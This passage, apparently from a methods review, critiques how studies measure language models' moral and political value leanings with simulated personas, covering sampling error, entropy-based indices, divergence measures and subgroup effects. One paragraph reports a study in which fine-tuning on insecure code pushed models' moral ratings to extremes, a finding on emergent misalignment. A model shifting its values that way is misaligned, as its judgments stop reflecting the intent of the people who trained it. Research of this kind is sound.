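| 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.13 |

Using 600 personas with one wording is hardly better than using 60 personas ten times each, because the single wording contributes an error of 0.2 in both designs. Asking the 60 personas ten different wordings instead of repeating one halves the standard error without adding requests. With one answer per combination, the best ratio of personas to wordings is $\sigma_a^2/\sigma_b^2$, the variance between personas divided by the variance between wordings. Here the ratio is ten to one, which gives about 77 personas and 8 wordings.

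If only the pooled mean matters, it is even more efficient to create 600 personas and assign 60 of them at random to each of ten wordings, instead of giving every wording to every persona. The standard error of the pooled mean falls to 0.07. However, comparisons between wordings become less precise because each wording has different personas. The difference between two wordings has a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.08 when the same 60 personas answer both.

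An analysis that ignores the wording is most misleading when the sample is large. With one wording, the usual 95% confidence interval in this example would contain the average over all wordings only 39% of the time with 200 personas and 24% of the time with 600, because the interval narrows but stays centred on the wrong value. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers. Intervals based on a single grading model and prompt performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the correct value only 78% of the time. For survey experiments with simulated people, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test designed to give stable results across equivalent wordings.

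Evidence from other tasks also suggests using few repeats. On MMLU, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of requests for more questions and then for more wordings. Messing's best plans still came from small pilot studies, because the size of each source of variance differs between tasks. It also differs between models, as *Measured or Real?* (2026) found when it analysed 15 models' answers to school science questions under 32 prompt configurations. For one small Qwen model, 73% of the variance in accuracy came from the number of worked examples in the prompt, whereas for its predecessor 71% came from the wording.

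A pilot for a value study could use 20 personas, five wordings and two repeats, or 200 requests per item. It would give a good estimate of how much answers vary by chance but a poor estimate of how much they vary with wording. If five wordings of one item show a standard deviation of 0.2, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57. Pooling the estimates over many items helps, provided that the wordings do not affect all the items in the same way.

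The number of items also limits precision if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about concern for harm in general, not just about six particular questions. If the true averages of possible Harm items have a standard deviation of 0.6, a score based on six of them has a standard error of 0.24, however many personas answer. This error matters a great deal for the claim that a model gives more weight to harm than to purity, but not for a comparison of two models on the same questionnaire if both tend to rate the same items highly.

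### What agreement between persona sets proves

Lee and colleagues used three persona sets that differed only in their random seed (the number that starts a random generator). For every model, the scores from the three sets had an average correlation of at least 0.989 on the MFQ-30 and 0.994 on the PVQ-RR. Lee and colleagues conclude that the leanings belong to the models, not the personas.

A correlation this high is what one would expect from 200 personas even if the personas had a strong effect. If a value's score varies between personas with a standard deviation of one full point, its average over 200 personas has a standard error of

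$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.07.$$

GPT-4o's ten PVQ-RR scores are much further apart than that. In the first persona set they range from −1.75 for Power to +0.59 for Benevolence, with a standard deviation of about 0.74. When two persona sets measure the same ten underlying scores with independent errors, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{0.74^2}{0.74^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.99.$$

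If every score had a scatter of two points across personas, close to the most that a scale from 0 to 5 allows, the expected correlation would still be 0.96. It depends mainly on the number of personas and the distances between the values. With 20 personas instead of 200 and a scatter of one point, the expected correlation would be about 0.92.

The differences between GPT-4o's published value scores in the three sets imply a standard error of about 0.05. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{200}$ gives a typical standard deviation between personas of nearly 0.7 points, which includes chance variation. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points for Tradition, which scored 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09 in the three sets. Estimates from three sets are rough, especially for a single value, but they are consistent with the strong effect of religion on Tradition. The data behind the near-perfect correlations therefore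 contain evidence that personas affected the answers.

The ranking of values can change between sets even when the correlations are high. Self-Direction, Tradition and Conformity have similar scores for GPT-4o, and their order was different in each of the three sets. These changes in order barely lower the correlation, because it depends mostly on values whose scores are far apart, above all Power.

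Lee and colleagues also report that the variance of the responses falls as they add personas, and that each model's biases become "more pronounced and stable". They do not define this variance. If it is the variance of an average, it must fall in inverse proportion to the number of personas, whether or not the model has any leaning. For example, a fair die favours no number, but the variance of its average roll falls from 0.29 over ten rolls to 0.015 over 200. If it is the variance of single answers, adding personas would make the estimate of the variance more accurate but would not steadily lower it.

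In the same curves, Harm and Fairness also started with a lower variance than the other dimensions. With the same number of personas and items, a lower variance of the average means that the individual ratings were closer together. This fits the lower susceptibility of these two concerns in the study by Costa and colleagues.

New random seeds are still a useful check on sample size. If the three sets had disagreed, 200 personas would have been too few. But new seeds don't test the study's design, which was the same for all three sets, or the model's resistance to its personas. To measure that resistance, a researcher has to estimate how much ratings vary between personas after subtracting the variation due to chance.

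## Summarising answers across personas

The overall trend a researcher reports depends on how they summarise thousands of ratings. Lee and colleagues use seven summary measures. Some describe where the answers lie on the scale, others describe how concentrated they are, and one compares the answers with the no-persona baseline.

### Means, shares and heatmaps

The mean rating is the most familiar summary, and it reflects the order of the options. But a mean of 2.5 can come from personas that all answer near the middle or from personas split between the two ends. Reporting the standard deviation as well distinguishes these cases.

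A centred score shows only a value's relative priority within a model, so it can mislead readers who compare models. In the main results of Lee and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus has the lowest centred Harm scores, at about +0.1, and Llama 3 8B has the highest, at +0.8 to +0.9. Claude 3 Opus could still have rated harm higher than Llama 3 8B did. For example, Claude 3 Opus might average 4.4 on Harm and 4.3 overall, while Llama 3 8B averages 3.9 on Harm and 3.0 overall.

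The share of answers on the most frequent option measures concentration directly. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on one option. The share exceeded 95% in some cases and was around 40% in the least concentrated ones, compared with 17% if all six options were equally common. For single items, Lee and colleagues use the terms moderate, strong and very strong "belief" when this share reaches 50%, 70% and 90%. These labels can mislead, because a model that answers "slightly relevant" for 95% of its personas is very consistent but does not hold a strong belief in the ordinary sense.

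If a model divides its answers between "very relevant" and "extremely relevant", neither option may reach 50%, even though the personas almost agree. The combined share of the two most frequent options shows this agreement. It was 91% for Fairness and 89% for Harm, but only 62% to 68% for the other three dimensions. Lee and colleagues describe the two options as adjacent. Researchers should check this for each model, since the two most frequent options could also be at opposite ends of the scale.

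A heatmap shows every individual answer. Lee and colleagues plot 100 personas along one axis and the items along the other, and colour each cell by the chosen option. A horizontal stripe means that nearly every persona gave the same answer to an item. The personas appear in random order, which makes differences between groups hard to see. If a researcher sorts the columns by religion, a group that answers differently shows up as a block. Readers also tend to see a stripe when only 60% or 70% of the cells share a colour, so researchers should report numbers alongside the heatmap.

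### Entropy and the Inertia Index

Top shares use only one or two options, whereas entropy uses all six. It measures how unpredictable an answer is if someone picks it at random from the pool. If option $k$ has the share $p_k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Options that nobody chose contribute nothing. The entropy is 0 when all answers are the same and $\log_2 6 \approx 2.585$ when all six options are equally common. The Inertia Index of Lee and colleagues reverses and rescales it, so that 1 means complete concentration and 0 means an even spread:

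$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}.$$

Suppose 45% of the answers are 5, 45% are 4 and 10% are 3. Each of the larger shares contributes $-0.45 \log_2 0.45 = 0.518$ bits, and the smallest contributes $-0.10 \log_2 0.10 = 0.332$. The entropy is therefore 1.369 bits, and the index is $1 - 1.369/2.585 = 0.47$.

The index depends on how all the answers are distributed, so readers can't convert it directly into the share of the most frequent option. If that share is 60%, the index is 0.62 when all the remaining answers fall on one other option and 0.27 when they spread evenly over the other five.

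The table shows the results for the MFQ-30. The averages cover seven models, and the ranges show the lowest and highest model.

| Dimension | Inertia Index | Range over seven models | Share in top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.72 | 89% |
| Ingroup | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.33 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.27 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.26 | 62% |

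The most consistent result in the study is that Harm and Fairness have a higher index than the other three dimensions in all seven models. The average index over the five dimensions ranges from 0.17 for Llama 3 8B to 0.47 for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 8B has the lowest index on Harm but the highest centred Harm score, so a model can clearly favour a concern even when its ratings of that concern vary widely.

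### What can raise or lower the index

Entropy does not depend on the order of the options. The next table compares the distribution from the worked example with one that has the same shares assigned to different options.

| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Two most frequent options | Inertia Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% on 5, 45% on 4, 10% on 3 | 4.35 | 0.65 | 90% | 0.47 |
| 45% on 5, 45% on 0, 10% on 2 | 2.45 | 2.38 | 90% | 0.47 |

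In the first row, nearly all the personas consider the matter very or extremely relevant. In the second, the personas disagree as strongly as the scale allows. The index is 0.47 for both rows, close to the average for Harm, and only the standard deviation shows the difference between them.

A mean near the end of the scale also forces the index up, because it leaves little room for variation. If the ratings average 4.5, the index cannot be lower than about 0.47. At a mean of 4.0 the minimum is 0.24, and at 3.0 it is only 0.02. Harm and Fairness may therefore have a high index largely because the models rate them highly. Readers need the raw means next to the index to judge this.

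Pooling the items can distort the index in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues define one distribution for a whole dimension by combining the answers to its six items. If every persona gave a 5 to the same three items and a 2 to the other three, the personas would make no difference, but the pooled answers would be split evenly between two options and the index would be 0.61 instead of 1. If each of the six items always received a different rating, the index would be 0. Purity covers chastity, disgust and God's approval, so its low index could partly reflect differences between these items rather than an effect of the personas.

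The solution is to calculate the entropy for each item and then average the results, as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) does for simulated answers about retirement. That study also makes a common mistake by giving the maximum entropy for a seven-point scale as $\log_2 7 = 1.95$. The correct value is about 2.81 bits; 1.95 is the natural logarithm of 7. For an entropy of 1.63 bits, the wrong maximum would lower an index of 0.42 to 0.16.

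### Divergence from the no-persona baseline

To measure how far personas move a model from its baseline, Lee and colleagues define steerability as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the baseline distribution $P$ and the persona distribution $Q$. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another:

$$D_{KL}(P\|M) = \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k}.$$

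A direct comparison of $P$ and $Q$ can fail, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if an option occurs in the first distribution and never in the second. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids this by comparing both with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$JSD = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q\|M).$$

The result is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that share no option.

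Suppose a model without a persona always answers 4, while with personas it answers 3 in 25% of cases, 4 in 50% and 5 in 25%. The average distribution has 12.5% on 3, 75% on 4 and 12.5% on 5. The two parts are

$$D_{KL}(P\|M) = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} = 0.415,$$

$$D_{KL}(Q\|M) = 2 \times 0.25 \log_2 \frac{0.25}{0.125} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.75} = 0.208.$$

Half their sum is 0.31 bits.

On the MFQ-30, the average divergence was about 0.29 for both Harm and Fairness, and between 0.43 and 0.48 for the other three dimensions. Lee and colleagues conclude that high inertia goes together with low steerability, and that the two groups of dimensions differ in this way in all seven models.

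Their figures for single models support this claim for inertia but not for steerability. The divergence table has only six models, as Llama 3 8B is missing, and three of the six break the pattern:

| Model | Harm | Fairness | Ingroup | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
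| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.22 | **0.35** | **0.23** | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.30 | **0.48** | 0.55 | 0.49 | **0.33** |
| GPT-4o | **0.46** | 0.29 | 0.52 | **0.45** | 0.46 |

The bold figures mark the reversals. Personas moved Fairness further from the baseline than Ingroup in Claude 3 Sonnet, and further than Purity in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In GPT-4o, they moved Harm slightly further than Authority.

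The missing model, Llama 3 8B, probably breaks the pattern too. If the published averages include all seven models, its values work out by subtraction to about 0.37 for Harm and 0.36 for Purity. The difference is tiny, but rounding cannot reverse it. The averages over models therefore show a real tendency that does not hold in every model.

GPT-4o has the second-highest average on both the Inertia Index and the divergence. A high Inertia Index is not evidence that personas failed to change the model's answers, because both measures would reach their maximum of 1 if a model always answered 2 without a persona and always answered 5 with one.

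### Shift, spread and distance

The worked example produced a divergence of 0.31 bits, more than the averages for Harm and Fairness, even though the mean stayed at 4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence combines a shift of the whole distribution with a change in its spread, and it also ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance, which the studies of prompt wording used, at least takes the order into account. For ratings from 0 to 5 it is

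$$W = \sum_{i=0}^{4} |F_P(i) - F_Q(i)|,$$

where $F(i)$ is the share of ratings at or below $i$. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses this measure on a seven-point scale to show how far a model's moral judgments move after a change to the prompt. The next table applies the measures to a baseline that is always 4.

| Answers with personas | Change in mean | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
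|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on 3, 50% on 4, 25% on 5 | 0 | 0.31 bits | 0.5 points |
| 50% on 4, 50% on 5 | +0.5 | 0.31 bits | 0.5 points |
| All on 5 | +1 | 1 bit | 1 point |
| All on 0 | −4 | 1 bit | 4 points |

The Wasserstein distance distinguishes a move of one point from a move of four, which the divergence does not. But the distance is the same for the first two rows, and only the change in the mean shows that one of them has a net direction. Reporting both the distance and the change in the mean makes these differences visible. If the two are equal in size, all the movement went one way. If the distance is larger, some of the movement cancelled out in the mean.

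*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* handles this well for newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. It compares MFQ-30 ratings before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original models was 2.03 bits, compared with 0.57 bits after fine-tuning on secure code. These figures measure the size of the change but not its form, so the paper also includes histograms, which show that the answers moved to both ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, for example, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%.

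All these comparisons of pooled distributions discard the information about which persona gave which answer. Suppose the baseline is asked a question many times and its answers vary by chance, with 25% being 3, 50% being 4 and 25% being 5. Suppose also that 25% of the personas always answer 3, 50% always answer 4 and 25% always answer 5. The divergence is then 0, although the persona completely determines the answer. Detecting this requires asking each persona the same question several times.

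A small baseline sample causes the opposite error. If a model answers 4 and 5 equally often with and without personas, the true divergence is 0. A researcher who asks the question only once without a persona will get a single 4 or 5 and calculate a divergence of 0.31 bits.

### PersonaHub personas on a political test

These choices take a different form with a political questionnaire, which turns each persona's answers into a point on a map. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 personas from PersonaHub. The test has 62 statements, each with four options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It scores the respondent from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

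Most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map in all four models. The personas' positions were distributed similarly across models, but they were not centred on the models' own positions without a persona. So the average over many personas and the no-persona baseline are not interchangeable.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, extended the work to seven models, three of which had at least 70 billion parameters, and measured spread in two ways. The average distance is how far a typical persona lies from the centre of the cloud, and coverage is the share of grid squares that contain at least one persona.

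The two measures can move in different directions as model size increases. Coverage rose from 35% for Llama 3.1 8B to 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, while the average distance fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45. In the Qwen2.5 family both measures rose, coverage from 14% to 37% and distance from 0.76 to 1.28. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that larger models show both a broader range of positions and greater dispersion, but the Llama figures support only the broader range. One persona out of 200,000 is enough to fill a square, so a few unusual personas can raise coverage while most positions stay the same. Coverage also cannot fall as a study adds personas.

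Both studies also added the words "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona. The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes in both studies. The left-libertarian label had much less consistent effects, as the table shows for the four models in both studies. A negative shift is a move to the left.

| Model | Average distance, 2024 | Average distance, 2025 | Economic shift with "left-libertarian", 2024 | Economic shift with "left-libertarian", 2025 |
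|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.52 | 1.57 | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 1.52 | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.56 | 0.76 | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.16 | 1.23 | −1.99 | +1.12 |

The economic shift changed sign between the two studies in all four models, even though both studies used the same test and 200,000 PersonaHub personas. The later study cleaned up the persona descriptions first, which may explain part of the difference. Prompt wording is another plausible cause, because when Bernardelle and colleagues rephrased the prompt, the centre of Mistral's cloud moved by an average of 1.57 points, as far as its personas lie from the centre on average.

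Statistical significance did not indicate that these results would reverse. The shift of 0.16 points for Llama 3.1 8B in the earlier study was highly significant, but almost any difference is significant with 200,000 pairs of positions. Bernardelle and colleagues therefore interpret the shifts by their size and direction and treat the tests as supplementary.

GPT-5.1, a newer commercial model, answered as 100 of the personas. Its positions also shifted toward each label, and further for "right-authoritarian" than for "left-libertarian". This evidence is thin, and Bernardelle and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

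### How much variation to expect

An Inertia Index of 0.2 or 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how varied people's answers are. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, provide such a reference for a 44-item personality questionnaire with five options. They had eight models answer as 1,144 personas and compared the results with those of 2,058 people. Their summary is the effective number of options, which for one item is

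$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 5 if all five options are equally common. The split of 45%, 45% and 10% from the earlier example gives 2.4. Like entropy, it ignores the order of the options, but it is easier to picture.

People used 3.69 options per item on average. Seven of the eight models used fewer, from 1.36 to 3.58. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for role-play, used the fewest and chose the middle option 84% of the time. The same model used 4.27 options when it judged moral scenarios, so its concentration on one questionnaire is a poor guide to its concentration on another. The personas did not describe the people in the comparison group, so part of the gap between models and people could come from the choice of personas.

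The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, used 4.49 options and would look the most diverse in a table of item summaries. Xiao and colleagues also compared whole sets of 44 answers. They drew a neighbourhood around each person's answers and counted how many neighbourhoods contained at least one persona. The share was 6% for MiniMax-M2-Her and 80% for the best model. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied widely on each item, but their combinations were rare among people.

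More steerability is not necessarily an improvement either. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair being a model before and after its later training. The study changed one persona attribute at a time and measured how far the model's preference between two answers moved. In OLMo-3, the first stage of later training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. An average over attributes would have hidden this decrease.

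In a separate comparison with human surveys, the trained model in each pair always responded more strongly to personas, but it sometimes matched human answers less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage, but models still placed some groups in the opposite order from the survey. Zhou and colleagues note that they cannot separate responsiveness from the other effects of training. Even so, their results are a good reason not to treat a higher steerability score as a sign of a better simulation.

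### Which summaries to report together

A value study can cover most of these gaps with a short set of results for each model:

- **The answers themselves:** the share of each option on every item, with and without personas.
- **Level and priority:** the raw mean and standard deviation for each dimension, followed by the centred score.
- **Movement from the baseline:** the change in the mean and the Wasserstein distance, both in scale points, with the number of baseline answers.
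- **The role of the personas:** between-persona and within-persona variability, based on repeated questions.

The Inertia Index and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are also useful for comparison with earlier work. Researchers should calculate both for each item before averaging and state the base of the logarithm. They should also say whether they report the divergence or its square root, which some software returns instead. A divergence of 0.29 has a square root of 0.54, so mistaking the root for the divergence would make a modest difference look large.

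When a paper makes a claim about every model, each model's results belong in the main table so that readers can check the claim. The option shares matter most, because others can use them to recalculate the means, centred scores, entropies and distances. The MFQ-30 produces 180 option shares per model with personas and another 180 without, which is few enough to publish in an appendix.

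## What the average hides about individual answers

Option shares show how often a model chose each answer, but not which personas chose it. Drawing conclusions about single personas from pooled figures risks the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from figures about their group. The invented ratings below are for two hypothetical models that both answer 3 without a persona.

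| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Persona 4 | Persona 5 | Persona 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Model B** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The personas had no effect on Model A, but they changed every answer from Model B, raising half and lowering half. A larger set of personas drawn by the same rule would still give both models a mean near 3, so a stable mean is no evidence that individual answers are stable. The standard deviation distinguishes the two models, but it doesn't show which personas changed the answers.

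### Effects that cancel out

An attribute can have opposite effects in two subgroups and no effect on average. In Lee and colleagues' data, male and female personas had almost identical Tradition ratings. The models may have ignored sex, but a pattern like the following, with invented means, would look the same in the overall comparison.

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious personas | 3.8 | 4.2 | +0.4 |
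| Non-religious personas | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| **All personas, half of them religious** | **3.4** | **3.4** | **0** |

Lee and colleagues analysed one attribute at a time, so their figures cannot distinguish these cases. Comparing the effect of sex between religious and non-religious personas would distinguish them, but this takes more data. With 200 personas split equally among the four groups and a standard deviation of 1, the overall difference between men and women has a standard error of 0.14. The difference between the two subgroup effects has a standard error of 0.28, and reducing it to 0.14 would take 800 personas.

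With language models, a researcher can also run a cheaper test that is impossible with people, which is to present the same persona twice and change only the sex. This gives a separate estimate of the effect for each persona, and the other attributes cannot confound the comparison because they stay the same. Repeating each version a few times shows how much of each difference is due to chance.

### When most personas move against the average

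An average effect can even have the opposite sign from most individual effects. Political scientists have debated this problem in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between hypothetical candidates. Researchers usually report an attribute's effect on a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over respondents, opponents and the candidate's other attributes. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this average can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers.

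Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces an example from a draft of their paper, with five voters who rank four candidates.

| Rank | Voters 1 to 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Within each party, three of the five voters prefer the man. But if every candidate runs against each of the other three, the two men receive 14 of the 30 votes and the two women receive 16. The average effect of being a man is therefore −2/30, or −1/15. Those three voters care mostly about party and rank men only one place higher than women on average. The other two care mostly about sex and rank women two places higher, which outweighs the majority's weaker preference.

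The example assumes that every voter has a consistent ranking, that all four kinds of candidate are equally common, and that the minority cares more about the candidate's sex than the majority does. These assumptions are plausible, but they don't make the average wrong. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues defend it in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2022) because it measures the effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, which is what most election researchers study. They point out that a majority preference can be trivial. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal, yet handedness would hardly influence an election. Imai concludes that the two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree only about which quantity is useful. He adds that the dispute disappears if attributes don't interact with each other or with voters.

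The same choice arises with personas. Suppose that giving a persona children raises its Harm rating by 1 point in 40% of cases and lowers it by 0.5 points in the other 60%. The average effect is +0.1, even though the rating fell for most personas. The average is the right figure for predicting the pooled mean, but it is a misleading description of the typical persona. Persona studies have an advantage over conjoint experiments in this respect. Imai notes that estimating the share of voters who prefer an attribute requires a model of their preferences. A researcher who changes one attribute of a persona at a time can count how many ratings rose, fell or stayed the same.

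### A stable mean with unstable personas

The average can also stay the same while the personas' ranking changes. Suppose three personas score 2, 3 and 4 on Tradition after a conversation about chess, and 4, 2 and 3 after one about poetry. The average is 3 both times, but a different persona is the most traditional. In psychology, rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another on a value. Ipsative stability is how well one person's values keep their order, for example whether someone always rates benevolence above power.

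Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, measured both in 21 models from six families. The models played either 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction, such as Gandalf, or 50 real people. A second copy of the model played a human user and began a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the tested model received one item of the PVQ-40. The researchers repeated this for every item, then correlated the personas' scores on each value between every pair of topics. With five random seeds, this took 50,000 to 60,000 requests per model and persona set.

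Mixtral 8x7B Instruct kept its personas' positions best, with an average correlation of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Two studies of humans found correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues argue that this comparison gives the models an advantage, because years of growing up should change a person more than a conversation about chess would.

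The low correlations do not necessarily mean that the topics changed the personas' values. A correlation also falls when personas differ little from one another, because chance then has more influence on their order. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 and chance added 0.6, the expected correlation would be

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.41,$$

even if the topic had no effect. Chance probably contributed a good deal, since each value score came from only about four items and the answer options appeared in random order. Holding the same conversation twice would show how much.

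The experiment with longer conversations is more informative. Mixtral's rank-order stability with the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16 as the number of messages grew from 3 to 43, while its ipsative stability stayed high. Each persona still ranked the values in much the same order whatever the topic, but the personas became harder to tell apart. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the personas drifted towards a common value profile, and a further analysis supported this.

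Lee and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models' values are stable across many prompts. The ipsative results support that reading, but the rank-order results do not. A pooled mean could hardly show this difference, because the average may barely change when personas converge on a common profile.

Newer models may do better. In the ratings that Costa and colleagues collected, even the least robust of 15 models, DeepSeek V3, had about five times as much variance between personas as within them, so two runs of the same item would correlate at roughly 0.84. But that study repeated identical prompts at a low temperature, so it didn't test whether personas keep their positions after a conversation. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* applies the method of Kovač and colleagues to more recent models and adds a second questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory.

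### Matching each question but not the pattern

Averaging each question separately also hides how one persona's answers to different questions are related. In the next invented example, half of the people and half of the model's personas agree with each of two statements, one about obedience and one about chastity.

| Agrees with | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements | 45% | 25% |
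| Obedience only | 5% | 25% |
| Chastity only | 5% | 25% |
| Neither | 45% | 25% |

The marginal distributions match perfectly, but the two answers have a correlation of 0.8 among people and 0 among personas. The model has reproduced how popular each view is, but not the traditional outlook that connects them.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared simulated and human answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey, looking at both single questions and the correlations between them. They simulated ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, first with persona prompts given to the small model phi-3 and then with OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group, fine-tuned on Reddit posts by its members. Each simulated group answered every question 500 times. OpinionGPT came closer to the human answers on single questions,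 but the persona prompts reproduced the correlations slightly better. Neither method matched the human pattern of correlations.

Williams and colleagues correlated the groups' mean answers, so each of these correlations rests on ten points. The result shows that the models misjudge which views go together across groups, such as whether groups that value family more also respect authority more. Using group means to infer whether two views go together within one group would be another case of the ecological fallacy.

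When each item has its own prompt, answers from the same persona description cannot be correlated, because the chance variation in each answer is independent. Real people who share the same age, religion and income still differ in ways that affect many answers at once, as when one of two Catholic farmers is devout and the other is not. Asking all the items in one conversation makes correlated answers possible but does not guarantee them. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2025) examined answers within single sessions and found that standard prompts failed to produce human-like correlations between values.

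### When agreement stays the same on average

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared simulated answers with those of the individual people on whom the personas were based. They built each persona from eight attributes of one of about 2,350 American respondents to the World Values Survey, then asked Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B to answer 31 questions as that person. The models also answered without a persona. This gave more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs per model, with one answer per pair.

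| | Correct without persona | Correct with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |

Neither overall change was statistically significant. Without a persona, the model receives the same prompt for every respondent and will tend to give everyone the same answer. Its predictions of a person's answers were therefore hardly any better with eight facts about that person than with none.

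Accuracy barely changed for most questions, and a few questions accounted for the largest gains and losses. One of these was about confidence in the United Nations, where personas made exact matches more frequent in both models. Individual answers can change even when accuracy stays the same. If a model is right about 40 of 100 respondents both with and without personas, those may be the same 40 people or two entirely different groups.

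The largest changes tended to occur in small subgroups. For example, Qwen's accuracy for farm owners rose from 34% to 40%, but that subgroup had only four people and 124 answers, so chance could easily produce a change of this size. Taday Morocho and colleagues state in their abstract that personas often reduced performance significantly, yet only a handful of the roughly 180 subgroup comparisons they report reached even the 10% significance level, fewer than the 18 or so expected by chance alone.

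### Comparing religion, ethnicity and sex

Lee and colleagues argue from their subgroup results that models are "selectively permeable", meaning that personas change some values and leave others fixed. They measured each effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the answers. They report effects on Tradition of 1.42 for religion and 0.005 for sex, and an effect of 0.53 for ethnicity. Across all ten dimensions, the largest effect of sex was 0.17.

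These figures are not directly comparable, because each is the largest difference between any two categories of an attribute. Eight religions form 28 pairs, six ethnic groups form 15, and two sexes form one. With more pairs, the largest difference expected by chance is bigger. Having more categories also leaves fewer personas in each, which makes chance differences larger. Each persona set in this analysis had 50 personas, or about six per religion and 25 per sex.

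The next table estimates how large the biggest difference would be on average if an attribute had no effect. It assumes that the three models shared the same 150 personas, in three sets. The lower figure treats all answers to the three Tradition items as independent. The higher figure assumes that each persona gives the same answer to all three items with all three models.

| Attribute | Pairs | Expected from chance | Observed, Tradition | Observed, other nine dimensions |
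|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 28 | 0.22 to 0.66 | 1.42 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Ethnicity | 15 | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Sex | 1 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.02 to 0.17 |

Only the effect of religion on Tradition is far larger than chance would explain. Religion seems to affect the other nine dimensions more than sex does, but this could be entirely because religion has 28 pairs to compare and sex has only one.

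The effect on Tradition also comes almost entirely from non-religious personas, who average 2.48, while the seven religious groups together average 4.04. This comparison gives a $d$ of about 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.7 even if each persona's answers are completely dependent on one another. The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' further conclusion that the models distinguish between denominations. The largest gap between two religious groups is 0.56 points, or about 0.43 standard deviations, and seven groups of this size would show a largest gap of 0.2 to 0.6 by chance.

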